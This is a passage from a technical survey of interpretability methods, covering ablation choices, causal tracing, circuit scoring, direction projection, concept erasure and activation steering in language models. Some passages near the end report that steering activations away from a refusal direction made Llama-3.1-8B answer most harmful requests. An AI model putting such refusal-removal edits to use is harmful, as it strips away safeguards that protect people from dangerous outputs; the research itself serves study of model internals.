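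The evidence from circuits is similarly ambiguous. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that supposedly performs a task. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* searched for good circuits in GPT-2 small under each ablation and replaced everything outside them. For name-task circuits with 1,000 connections, the gap with trained constants was 32% smaller than with counterfactual ablation, 62% smaller than with mean ablation and 88% smaller than with resample ablation. The test used one constant per component at all token positions, so the constants could not encode what usually appears at each position in a prompt.

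Counterfactual ablation removes no more information than replacing a component's output with a constant, so deletion can't explain its larger gap. The paper concludes that even matched prompts spoof, meaning they give the rest of the model misleading information. But the constants may instead be improving the model's performance, which would explain the result equally well. This is a greater concern here because the search trains the constants of all the components together.

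The paper also compares its circuits with circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size as the manual one had a gap 29% smaller than the manual circuit's on the name task and 42% smaller on the year task. Under the other ablations, circuits with fewer connections than the manual ones had gaps 70–85% smaller. If the manual circuits contain the important parts, their gaps under the other ablations are misleadingly large. That would support optimal ablation, but researchers had found the manual circuits using some of the ablations now in question.

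The optimal gap can overstate or understate the effect of deleting a component. It is too large if every constant gives later layers somewhat misleading input, a possibility the paper acknowledges, and too small if the constant activates another mechanism that compensates.

### Noise

In 2022 Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing to study where models store facts. The method adds Gaussian noise to the words that name a subject, such as "Eiffel Tower", which lowers the probability of the right answer. It then restores single components to their original values and measures how much of the lost probability returns. Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda later compared noise with resampling, and Miller and colleagues cite their work for the point that noise can take a model well outside its usual activations.

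*Optimal ablation for interpretability* repeated causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject with a trained constant instead of using noise. The unedited model gave the right answer an average probability of 30.6%. Noise reduced this to 12.3% and the constant to 8.7%. The larger drop is consistent with the constant being "optimal", because noise leaves part of the subject in place and so is not a total ablation.

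The constant also showed more clearly than noise which layers the answer comes from. Restoring attention layers 30–34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, while no window of five layers recovered more than 20.2% with noise. For windows centred on layers 15–23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. Some of the higher peak may come from how the constant was trained, because the training objective rewards recovery when a component returns to its original value. This makes the low figure for the middle layers more convincing, because there was almost no recovery there even though the training favoured it.

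### Circuit scores that change with the ablation

Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, which is how well the model still performs the task when they ablate everything outside the circuit. For the name task, the score is the circuit's logit difference between the right and wrong names, as a percentage of the full model's. The manual circuit originally scored 87% under mean ablation of whole components at particular token positions.

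Miller and colleagues scored the same circuit again while varying these choices. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation. The difference was clear when they ablated whole components but not statistically significant when they ablated connections. Ablating connections at the specified positions raised the median score well above 100%, which means the circuit alone separated the two names more strongly than the full model does. This is worrying because the circuit's discoverers had specified it in terms of connections and positions.

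The score under mean ablation also rose steadily with the number of prompts in the average. This is expected, because resampling amounts to averaging over one prompt, and adding prompts gradually removes the details specific to each one. The original test averaged over only about seven prompts per template, so it fell somewhere between resampling and averaging over many prompts.

The sharpest contrast comes from a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When Miller and colleagues mean-ablated the whole model, it picked the right sport about a third of the time, as random guessing would. When they instead used values from a prompt about another athlete, both the whole ablated model and the circuit scored 0%. The other athlete always played a different sport, so the inserted values always favoured a wrong answer.

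A score of 0% is therefore much worse than having no information would give, and spoofing must account for the shortfall below a third. The score still shows that the circuit's own contribution was too weak to overcome the false one. Miller and colleagues add that the circuit's discoverers wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact and had not claimed to find the full circuit, so the low score doesn't refute them.

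Miller and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a circuit that completes the documentation of Python functions in a four-layer model. When they ablated connections, the circuit did much better under mean ablation than under resampling. The researchers who discovered the circuit had resampled whole components, and another choice might have led them to trust it more or less. This sensitivity makes circuits published by different researchers hard to compare, because no two of the seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues reviewed used the same combination of settings.

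### A head that mattered only under zero ablation

The choice of replacement can also reverse a finding about a single head. In May 2026 a hobbyist trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and looked for the attention head that drives one of its features, which fires when a word or phrase occurs for the second time. Every test sequence contained a pair of tokens and later repeated the first, so the model should predict the second.

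Zeroing head 3 in that layer cut the feature's value by 57%, while zeroing head 6, which mattered most for predicting the right token, cut it by 12%. When the hobbyist instead replaced each head's output with its average over the same sequences, the feature rose by 7% for head 3 and 1% for head 6, and no head changed it by more than about 14%. So it looked as if one head drove the feature only when the heads were zeroed.

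The hobbyist blamed zero ablation, arguing that a head never outputs exactly zero in training. But the result from mean ablation is also weak evidence, because every sequence in the average contained a repeat. If head 3 signals a repeat on all of them, its average output contains that signal, and mean ablation leaves it in place.

The measure is also a problem, because an SAE feature's value depends linearly on the activation it reads while the feature is active. As the first-order formulas imply, mean ablation then barely changes the feature's average value, however much the head contributes. The test can detect some effects, since mean-ablating head 6 lowered a different feature by about 30%, as zeroing it did. But most heads would produce a change near zero whether or not they are important. An average over sequences without repeats would be a better replacement for testing whether head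 3 signals repeats.

### Where different ablations agree

Zero and mean ablation should give similar results when a component's average output is close to zero, because both then replace the output with nearly the same value. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) found that averages close to zero are common among the individual numbers inside attention heads. The study ablated randomly chosen numbers in three language models and an image model. Ablating a random half of these numbers in Mistral 7B reduced next-token accuracy from 60% to 50% with mean ablation and to 48% with zero ablation.

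Inserting each number's most common value did slightly better, at 51%, while resampling left only 18–27%. The resampled values came from random characters, random tokens or generated text, which made them less suitable than values from another prompt of the same task. But no method was best in every case. With 90% of the numbers ablated in the model RoBERTa, values from random tokens gave the lowest loss.

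Mean and resample ablation gave fairly similar results in *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023), a study of heads that move a token on to the next in a sequence, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday". The researchers ablated one such head in Pythia-1.4B on ordinary text to find which kinds of prediction it had helped. Predicting the next item in a sequence accounted for 38.2% of the head's benefit under mean ablation and 33% under resample ablation.

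Those figures cover only the head's direct contribution to the output. When the researchers also let the ablation affect later layers, the shares were 27% and 30%, so including those later effects mattered more than the choice between a mean and a resampled value. Given the GPT-2 results, zero ablation is the more likely source of disagreement, but the study did not test it.

The broadest agreement between zero and mean ablation comes from *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026). Li and Subramani built circuits for six tasks in five models of up to about 4 billion parameters, then zero-ablated each circuit and measured how much accuracy fell. Ablating a circuit made of heads and MLP layers hurt other tasks about as much as its own, so these circuits were not task-specific. Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were much more specific.

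Li and Subramani then repeated the tests with mean ablation, replacing outputs with their averages over altered versions of the prompts instead of with zero. For circuits of heads and MLP layers, the accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97, and the conclusion about specificity did not change. For neuron circuits, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.80, depending on how they chose the neurons. The largest differences were in two Llama models. In these models, the score for how much a circuit matters compared with a random set of the same size fell from 0.48 and 0.49 under zero ablation to 0.39 and 0.36 under mean ablation.

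This is good evidence that their general conclusions don't depend on choosing zero or the mean, but it is much weaker evidence about single components. Each ablation removed a whole circuit at once, and the measure was whether the top answer remained correct. Damage that large can hide differences between replacements that would determine the conclusion about one head.

### Different ablations for different questions

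Miller and colleagues argue that a set of prompts defines a circuit only once the experimenter has also chosen an ablation. Their clearest example is a tiny transformer whose algorithm they knew in advance because its weights were compiled from a program. At each position, the model computes the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection, from the input to an attention head, contributes only information about position. Positions are the same on every input, so resampling leaves this information intact and the connection appears unnecessary. Zeroing the connection removes this information, which the model needs.

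An earlier study by Conmy and colleagues counted the connection as part of the true circuit and found that three automatic search methods failed to recover that circuit fully. Those methods used resampling or an approximation to it. One already ablated connections, and Miller and colleagues adapted the other two, which had worked on whole components, to do the same. When the target was instead the circuit needed under resampling, all three methods recovered it perfectly. Either circuit can be the correct answer, depending on whether working out the position counts as part of the task.

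For the name task, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation if it should include only the mechanism that selects which name. The second recommendation is sounder. Zeroing removes the signal that a name comes next, but it also removes constant offsets that carry no information, such as the 100 that one head adds on every input. Replacing the output with its average over ordinary text would largely remove the name signal while keeping these offsets.

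García-Carrasco and colleagues note that zero ablation is equivalent to deleting the component from the network, while mean ablation is equivalent to replacing it with a fixed bias. Someone who wants to shrink a model therefore has good reason to test whichever of these changes they plan to make. Resampling tests whether the component's output has to match the current input, and using the output from a matched prompt tests whether it has to match one particular detail of that input.

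Optimal ablation measures how well the model could have done without the component's information about the input. Among total ablations, this measure has a single value. But it reflects what the rest of the network could do with a helpful constant, which is not always what it does on ordinary inputs. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* acknowledges that there may be no rigorous way to show that any one measure of importance is correct.

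## Projecting a direction out

Projection-out subtracts only the part of an activation that lies along a direction $v$:

$$x' = x - (x\cdot v)\,v.$$

Projecting out a direction $v$ is in effect a zero ablation of a single number, the projection $x \cdot v$. It therefore has the main problem of zero ablation, which is that this number may not be zero when the concept is absent.

### Whether zero means absent

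Suppose the projection $z = x \cdot v$ centres on 5 for inputs without the concept and on 9 for inputs with it, and that ordinary inputs give values between 3 and 11. Projection-out sets $z$ to 0 for every input, which is outside this range. The two groups' centres differ by only 4, but the edit lowers the projection by about 9 on inputs with the concept, and even on inputs without it by about 5.

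Projecting a direction out can produce an effect unrelated to the concept. For example, a later layer might compute $\max(0, 3 - z)$, where $z$ is the activation's component along the direction. If $z$ is at least 3 on every ordinary input, with or without the concept, the layer outputs 0 on all of them. Projection sets $z$ to 0, so the output becomes 3. An experimenter who sees the behaviour change will probably conclude that the model was using the concept.

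Researchers usually find $v$ by subtracting one group's average activation from the other's. Adding the same vector to every activation shifts all the projections and so changes how much projection-out removes. It leaves the difference between the averages unchanged, so calculating $v$ doesn't reveal the shift.

In *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) argue that researchers have treated the zero vector as a default without justification. Typical activations are often far from zero, and most behaviours in a network are typically present to some degree. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and plain projection-out ignores that constant.

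### Resetting to the concept-free mean

The correction measures activations from a reference point $x_0$ instead of from zero. One writes $x = x_0 + (x - x_0)$ and projects $v$ out of the displacement only:

$$x' = x_0 + (x - x_0) - \big((x-x_0)\cdot v\big)v = x - (x\cdot v)v + (x_0\cdot v)v.$$

Every edited activation now has the projection $x_0 \cdot v$. Marshall and colleagues choose $x_0$ so that the edited activations have the same average projection as activations on inputs without the concept. If $\mu_-$ is the average activation on those inputs, then $x_0 \cdot v = \mu_- \cdot v$, which is 5 in the example. The layer that computes $\max(0, 3-z)$ then stays at 0, as it should.

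The corrected edit clamps the projection to a constant taken from data. Marshall and colleagues also add a multiple $\alpha$ of the difference between the two group averages, so the projection in the example becomes $5 + 4\alpha$. This equals the average without the concept when $\alpha$ is 0 and the average with it when $\alpha$ is 1.

They tested this on ten language models, with refusal as the behaviour. The clearest difference from plain projection-out came in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network. Plain projection-out made the model output digits and fragments of words, while the corrected version gave coherent text on the topic of the prompt. The paper prints only one prompt for this comparison, so it doesn't show how often plain projection-out produces incoherent output. But the two formulas differ only by a constant vector, so the incoherent output isn't evidence that the model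 needed the information along $v$.

The concept-free mean is also an imperfect zero point. In Llama 3 8B, the behaviour depended least on the prompt at $\alpha = -0.5$ and $\alpha = 1.5$, somewhat outside the range between the two averages. Marshall and colleagues suggest that the directions may be flawed or the edit may not fully erase the concept.

There is also a case for setting $z$ to a third constant, its overall mean. *LEACE* (2023), which introduces least-squares concept erasure, proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. The result covers convex losses, which include the usual ones for training classifiers. If there are two classes and $v$ lies along the difference of their averages, setting $z$ to any constant meets this condition. Values of 0, 5 and 7 therefore erase the concept equally well against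 a linear probe. The method uses the overall mean because that changes the activations least.

If the two groups are equally common and we ignore the spread within each, the options compare as follows.

| Edit | New projection | Change without the concept | Change with the concept | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain projection-out | 0 | −5 | −9 | 53 |
| Reset to the concept-free mean | 5 | 0 | −4 | 8 |
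| Reset to the overall mean | 7 | +2 | −2 | 4 |

The right value for the projection depends on the experimenter's question, so the smallest edit is not always the right one. A projection of 7 favours neither group, so it suits an experimenter who wants to know how well the model performs without this information, though few inputs may produce that value. An experimenter who wants to know what the model would do if the concept were absent needs a projection of 5, the value it takes in that case.

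### Why one direction can give a false null

Choosing the constant well doesn't help if the activation also encodes the concept elsewhere. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which the activation is $(y, y)$, where $y$ is 0 or 1, and a probe reads only the first number. Projecting out the probe's direction leaves $(0, y)$. If later layers use the second number, performance stays the same and $y$ looks irrelevant, even though the model depends on it completely. If they use the first number, performance collapses even though $y$ can still be read from the second.

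Training a new probe on the edited activations takes little compute and tests whether the edit removed the concept. Jiang removed one direction in small models trained on three tasks, and the new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. When a new probe can still recover the concept, the edit has not removed it, so neither a large effect nor a null result can show whether the model needs the concept.

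How much this counts against single directions depends on how one finds them. In the example, the difference of averages points along $(1,1)$, and projecting that out gives $(0,0)$, which removes both copies. *LEACE* proves that the same method works for any two-valued concept, because removing the difference of averages makes the averages equal, and no linear probe trained with a convex loss can then recover the concept. Jiang removed the direction of a logistic-regression probe, which has no such guarantee. A concept with more than two values generally needs more than one direction, however one finds them.

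Even with a difference of averages, a null result has other possible explanations:

- The concept may survive in a nonlinear form. Two groups can have the same average and still differ in, say, how widely their activations scatter.
- Some linear information may remain by another standard. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal averages do not stop every linear score from ranking members of one group above members of the other more often than chance.
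- Later layers may recover the concept from other token positions and write it back into the residual stream.
- The direction may carry too little variation for its removal to matter. This can happen when researchers train a probe on rescaled activations and convert its direction back. In a pretrained Mamba model, Jiang found a probe direction with no more variance than a random one. Removing it cost 0.02% of performance on a task where erasing a larger subspace cost most of it.

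### Erasing every direction a probe can find

Jiang replaces the single-direction test with one that keeps projecting out directions until probes fail. The idea comes from *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), which tested whether language models use the grammatical information that probes find in them. The method removes a property from the activations and measures how much worse the model gets at its main task. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that this assumes some procedure can remove the property without affecting anything else.

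To remove the property, Elazar and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property, projected out the directions it used, trained a new classifier on what was left, and repeated this until no classifier beat always guessing the most common label. Each round can remove as many directions as the property has labels, so the total grows quickly.

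They applied this to the last layer of BERT, an early language model whose activations have 768 entries. A probe could read where phrases start with 85% accuracy, but removing 36 directions for this property left word prediction accuracy at 94%. This null result is more convincing than one from removing a single direction, but it applies only to that layer. The researchers suggest that the model may use phrase boundaries earlier. Removing coarse parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) took 264 directions and lowered word prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%.

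Removing this many directions may do damage whichever ones they are, so Elazar and colleagues also removed equal numbers of random directions. For coarse parts of speech, random removal left accuracy at 90%, which supports the claim that the model uses part-of-speech information. For grammatical dependency labels, removing the 738 directions the procedure found cut accuracy to 7%, but removing 738 random ones cut it to 12%, because hardly any of the activation is left after an edit that large.

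A second control was to give the model the correct labels back and retrain its output layer. If the projection had removed only the labelled property, this should have restored performance. For dependency labels, accuracy recovered only to 74%, so the projection had probably removed other useful information as well.

Jiang ran the same kind of erasure inside four-layer models whose activations have 128 entries. One task was parity, which means determining whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, and another was tracking a sequence of permutations of three objects. The five architectures were a transformer, two versions of Mamba and two older recurrent networks. Jiang measured each drop in accuracy as a share of the model's accuracy above chance.

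Removing one probe direction reduced performance by 0 to 4.9% on these two tasks. Erasing the subspace that the repeated probes found reduced it by 78 to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while erasing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by at most 3.9%. The near-zero effects of removing single directions therefore greatly understated how much the models relied on the erased subspaces.

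Other results make this contrast less clear. In an appendix that uses a different protocol, removing a single direction lowers performance on parity by 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer. In seven of the ten combinations, some runs reached the limit of 100 removed directions while the probes were still above chance. After the erasure, an LSTM, one of the recurrent networks, had lost almost all its performance, but a new probe could still read parity with 86% accuracy. Jiang's own objection to single-direction tests applies here, because the information was still partly available and the drop may reflect the loss of the form the model used.

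The tenth combination, Mamba on parity, lost only 0.46 on average and varied widely between training runs. In one run, removing 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy to 51%, essentially chance, but the model still solved the task. This is better evidence that the model can solve the task without a linearly readable form of parity than any of the null results from removing a single direction. However, the model could have kept parity in a nonlinear form.

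### When the subspace is too large

The number of directions at which removal becomes destructive in itself is not fixed. In Jiang's third task, counting open brackets, the erasure removed 100 of the 128 dimensions in every model, and removing random subspaces of that size lowered performance by 0.31 to 0.64. Removing 32 random directions lowered it by less than 0.04 in the transformer and the Mamba models, but by 0.14 and 0.28 in the older recurrent networks.

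The effect of removing random directions depends on the task as well as the model. In Pythia-160M, a pretrained transformer with 768 dimensions, removing 256 random directions reduced performance by 0.42 on bracket counting but by only 0.02 on parity. A random control therefore has to use the same task, layer and number of directions as the targeted edit.

Even a matched control is little help when both edits badly damage the model. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of the BERT study and found that random removal did more harm than targeted removal for two of three properties. They then tried LEACE, described above, and mean projection, which uses the difference between each class's average and the average of the other classes. Both methods remove far fewer directions. The table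 gives the percentage of words predicted correctly, which was 94% before any edit.

| Property | Iterative: targeted | Iterative: random | Mean projection: targeted | Mean projection: random | LEACE: targeted | LEACE: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 9 | 5 | 79 | 94 | 87 | 94 |
| Fine parts of speech | 15 | 5 | 65 | 94 | 71 | 94 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73 | 90 | 87 | 94 | 90 | 94 |

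According to Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, the iterative method removed 779 directions for dependency labels, while the other two methods removed 41. The smaller edits support the original conclusion that BERT uses all three properties, but they suggest that it depends on them much less than the first figures implied. Accuracy without dependency labels is 79% or 87% with the smaller edits, compared with 9% with the iterative method.

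The erasure method can also change where the effect appears. *LEACE* reports that iteratively removing part-of-speech information from BERT, which took out 360 dimensions, had its largest effect at layer 6. The smaller erasure took out 17 dimensions, and its effect was small before layer 8 and peaked at layer 11. A researcher using only the iterative method would have looked for the mechanism in the wrong part of the network.

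LEACE also does less damage because of how it decides what to subtract. For a two-valued concept with group averages $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ and overall mean $\mu$, its formula reduces to

$$x' = x - \big(w\cdot(x-\mu)\big)(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

Plain projection-out uses the same vector to measure the activation and to change it. This method still changes the activation along the difference of averages, $\mu_+ - \mu_-$, but the measuring vector $w$ can point in a different direction. Among all vectors with $w \cdot (\mu_+ - \mu_-) = 1$, the method chooses the one for which $w \cdot x$ varies least. If unrelated features also vary along the difference of averages, $w$ can partly cancel their contribution to $w \cdot x$, so the edit preserves more of their variation.

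### Removing a direction at every layer

After an edit at one layer, later layers can compute the concept again, so some researchers remove it from every layer. *LEACE* erases part-of-speech information from each layer's input, one layer at a time because each edit changes the activations that the next layer receives. This raised LLaMA 7B's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random subspaces left it at 0.69.

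An older method, spectral attribute removal, raised the loss to 3.24. It also makes the class averages equal, so by that standard the difference between 1.73 and 3.24 can't come from erasing parts of speech more thoroughly. The older method has no constant term and doesn't adjust for correlations between features. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two omissions, but it shows that errors in the form of the edit can account for more of the measured effect than erasing the concept does.

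Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, used plain projection-out at all 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B. The prompts asked for writing with a mildly unkind or otherwise inappropriate slant, and the model sometimes derailed, meaning it asked a clarifying question instead of answering. The direction was the average activation at layer 40 before derailed responses minus the average before other responses. Jalal-Kamali computed it on 50 prompts, tested it on 50 others, and then swapped the halves.

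Derailed answers fell from 21 to 9 of 50 in one half and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction instead left 19 and 23 derailed. The random edit changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 answers, so it affected the model but had almost no effect on derailment. The directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82, so neither is likely to be an accident of the prompts.

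This is fairly good evidence that the direction matters for derailing. The random control is weaker than it looks because Llama's activations have 8,192 entries, so a random direction accounts on average for only about one part in 8,192 of an activation's squared length, and the fitted direction may account for much more. Controls with variance similar to the fitted direction's, which Jiang used in the small models, would be a fairer comparison. The test also doesn't show which of the 80 removals mattered. The same question arises when a refusal direction is removed at one layer or at all layers.

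*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) shows why the edited answers need checking as well. The researchers disabled attention heads in eleven models until a classifier judged the output to resemble aphasia, a language disorder usually caused by brain damage. They found 54 sets of heads that had this effect. They also computed directions for aphasia and two of its types by subtracting average activations on healthy speakers' transcripts from those on patients' transcripts. They then projected the matching direction out after every layer of the damaged model.

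By the classifier's count, this undid 53 of the 54 impairments. But the classifier labelled 52 of those 53 answers as scrambled machine text and none as healthy speech. Each of three random directions undid 50 or 51 impairments. An answer counted as a success once it stopped resembling the targeted disorder, even if it had become gibberish, so almost any disturbance could pass the test.

The researchers also removed the directions from undamaged models. All 54 answers changed, and 20 failed a fluency check for repetition and text not found in a dictionary. For Qwen3.5-9B, removing the aphasia direction raised the classifier's probability of aphasia from 0.006 to 0.848 on a prompt about making a sandwich.

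An unsuitable zero point could explain that last result. Suppose healthy text has an average projection of −9 and aphasic text one of −5. The direction points from healthy to aphasic, but projecting it out sets every projection to zero, which moves healthy text past the aphasic average. The study did not record how large a component each removal took out. Measuring the two groups' average projections would show whether this happened, without further edits to the model.

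## Adding a fixed vector

Additive steering replaces every activation $x$ with $x + \alpha s$, where $s$ is a unit vector and the coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength. The vector is usually the difference between two groups' average activations, scaled to unit length, and a group can be as small as one prompt. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted a model's activation on "Hate" from its activation on "Love" and added a multiple of the difference while the model continued "I hate you because". The model wrote a declaration of love instead of the insult it wrote without the edit. Adding the "Love" activation alone didn't work. Subtracting "Hate" removes what the two activations share, which could otherwise make up much of the vector.

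### One coefficient, many strengths

Adding a vector changes both an activation's length and its angle to the concept direction. Most current transformers normalise the activation before each attention or MLP step by dividing it by its root-mean-square size, so the input to that step depends on the activation's direction and hardly at all on its length.

Let $r$ be the activation's length and $c$ its cosine with $s$. Addition raises the part along $s$ from $rc$ to $rc + \alpha$ and leaves the rest, of length $r\sqrt{1-c^2}$, as it was. The new cosine is

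$$c' = \frac{rc+\alpha}{\sqrt{(rc+\alpha)^2 + r^2(1-c^2)}}.$$

Suppose $r = 10$, $c = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 10$. The part of the activation along $s$ goes from 1 to 11, the rest stays at 9.95, and the length rises to 14.8, so the cosine becomes 0.74. Normalisation now divides by 14.8 instead of 10, which shrinks the rest to 67% of its previous normalised size. If the activation has length 40 and the same starting cosine, adding 10 raises the cosine to only 0.33, and the rest keeps 95% of its normalised size.

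The same coefficient is therefore a strong edit on one activation and a mild one on another, and part of its effect may come from suppressing other content. This suppression was large in early experiments. Turner and colleagues' vector for anger (the activation on "Anger" minus the one on "Calm") worked in GPT-2 XL at a coefficient of 10, which made it nearly ten times as long as the activations it was added to and shrank the prompt's own content to about a tenth of its usual size. The text may have stayed coherent partly because the edit covered only two token positions and later words kept their own activations at that layer.

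A fixed coefficient affects activations more unevenly the more their lengths vary. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured these lengths three quarters of the way through seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. At the last token of a prompt, the standard deviation was 6–9% of the mean in the Llama and Qwen models but 53% in Gemma-2-9B. Across all tokens in a prompt, it was at least about as large as the mean in every model, partly because the first token's activation is often far longer than the others.

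Researchers use several units to make strengths comparable. *From Stories to Features* (2026) multiplies a unit vector by the layer's average activation length, and *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) likewise states strength as a fraction of the activations' length. Scaling by an average makes strengths comparable across layers and models, but it doesn't adjust for differences in activation length between tokens. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, instead set each vector's coefficient so that the model's prediction loss rises by 0.5. This equalises how much the vectors harm the model's predictions, but they can still move the activation by different distances.

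### Testing angle and length separately

To separate the two changes, Aparin and Gaintseva solve the formula above for the coefficient that takes each token to a target cosine $\gamma$:

$$\alpha = r\sqrt{1-c^2}\cdot\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}} - rc.$$

They compared this edit with five others that use the same direction.

| Edit | What it does | Same cosine for every token | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
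| Plain addition | Adds $\alpha s$ | No | Changes |
| Renormalised addition | Adds $\alpha s$, then restores the length | No | Stays the same |
| Matched addition | Adds $\alpha s$ with a separate $\alpha$ for each token | Yes | Changes |
| Spherical steering | Turns the activation to cosine $\gamma$ | Yes | Stays the same |
| Fixed rotation | Turns every activation by the same angle | No | Stays the same |
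| Scaled spherical steering | Turns to cosine $\gamma$, then multiplies by $\beta$ | Yes | $\beta$ times the original |

For edits that don't fix each token's cosine, they tuned the strength until the average cosine reached the target. They tested seven models on four datasets, one on truthfulness, one on toxicity and two on sentiment.

When Aparin and Gaintseva scaled every activation to length one, leaving only its direction, the accuracy of probes for these concepts stayed within a percentage point of its original value in all 28 combinations of model and dataset. Probes that received only the length scored between 45% and 58%, close to chance. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, a sentiment probe scored 92.5% on full activations, 92.4% on direction alone and 53.4% on length alone. Probe accuracy is evidence of association, so length may still affect the output in some other way.

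The scaled version of spherical steering tests that directly because it changes the length but not the angle. Damage is measured by perplexity on ordinary text, relative to the unedited model, where perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss per token.

| Target cosine | Perplexity ratio, original length | Perplexity ratio, length × 1.2 | Task score change, original length | Task score change, length × 1.2 |
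|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.5 | +4.8 |

At the highest target cosine, letting the length grow by a fifth lowers perplexity from 152 times its normal value to 84 times, but the model's text is broken either way. The task score barely changes in percentage points. At a cosine of 0.3, which already gives most of the available gain on the tasks, the length makes almost no difference.

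Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more room for content other than the concept. This is hard to reconcile with normalisation, since multiplying the whole activation by 1.2 leaves the next layer's input unchanged. However, the later layers' outputs are then added to a longer vector, so they change its direction less. If those outputs are partly a faulty response to an unusual input, reducing their influence would lower the perplexity.

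At high targets, matched addition was far more stable than spherical steering, although the two differ only in the length of the edited activation. Plain and renormalised addition also differ only in length, but they performed about equally well. Length may have mattered only in the first comparison because the matched edits turn the very long activation at the start of a prompt as far as any other, while a fixed coefficient barely turns it. Fixed rotation also turns that activation, and at high strength it raised perplexity much more than renormalised addition did, although both preserve length.

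### The case for pure rotation

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, argue that steering should only rotate activations, because activation lengths grow from layer to layer, which makes coefficients hard to tune, and because normalisation discards length. If one equalises the lengths afterwards, adding a vector is equivalent to a rotation of less than 180 degrees, and projecting out the concept direction is equivalent to a rotation that ends 90 degrees from it.

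The probe results support the premise that direction encodes the concept. The disagreement about preserving length is smaller than it appears because the two methods edit different activations. Vu and Nguyen edit the normalised copy of the residual stream that each attention or MLP step receives, and the length of this copy is already nearly constant. Aparin and Gaintseva edit the residual stream itself, where a change in length persists.

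The papers also rotate in different planes. Spherical steering rotates within the plane that contains the activation and the concept direction, so it shrinks the part of the activation orthogonal to the concept direction, as addition does after normalisation. Vu and Nguyen prefer one fixed plane for all inputs, built from the concept direction and the main axis along which that direction varies across layers. The part of the activation outside this plane keeps its size, which limits how closely the activation can align with the concept direction. If the part inside the plane has length 2 and the whole activation has length 10, no rotation in the plane can raise the activation's cosine similarity with the concept direction above 0.2.

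Qwen2.5-7B had a perplexity of 2.6 without steering. Its highest perplexity at any angle was 2.7 when steered in the fixed plane and 33.5 when steered in the activation's own plane. Vu and Nguyen attribute the difference to unrelated features in the activation's own plane, but some of it may come from edits being smaller in the fixed plane.

When they compared rotation with carefully tuned addition in the same plane, the results were almost indistinguishable. On 104 harmful requests, the two edits produced the same rate of harmful answers in each of the six models according to one classifier, and rates that differed by at most two points according to the other. Rotation is easier to tune because an angle has a limited range, but an experimenter would have drawn the same conclusion from either edit.

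Projecting out the refusal direction would have led to a different conclusion. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering away from this direction raised the rate of harmful answers from 6% to 82%, while projecting it out left the rate at 6%. A likely reason is that harmful and harmless requests tend to have projections of opposite sign on this direction. Projecting out sets the projection to zero, which lies between the two groups, while subtracting a large enough vector moves a harmful request to the harmless side.

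### What an added feature makes the model write

Since the added vector doesn't depend on the feature's current value, it can have a large effect on inputs where the feature is never active. Turner and colleagues added a "weddings" vector to GPT-2 XL on the prompt "I went up to my friend and said". At the best layer, over 90% of the completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without the edit.

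The paper takes the success of such edits as evidence that models use the information in these directions. But the edits show only that adding the vector can control the model's behavior. Later layers may not rely on the vector when the model processes ordinary text about weddings.

Steering with a feature may also produce text unlike the text that activates it. Chalnev and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B with single SAE features, generated 896 short texts for each, and ran the texts back through the model to find which features were more active than in unsteered text. When they added the decoder vector of a feature that fires on the names of months, the model wrote the digits of years. The features that became more active included one for the last digit of a year and one for the third digit of a year in the 2000s. The month feature was not among the ten largest increases.

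The feature fires only on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", where a year often comes next. So "month in a date" correctly describes what activates the feature, and "a year comes next" correctly describes what it promotes. But a researcher who only added the vector would probably have called it a year feature. Chalnev and colleagues describe the example as cherry-picked, though they found others, including a feature that fires on "say" and promotes "hello".

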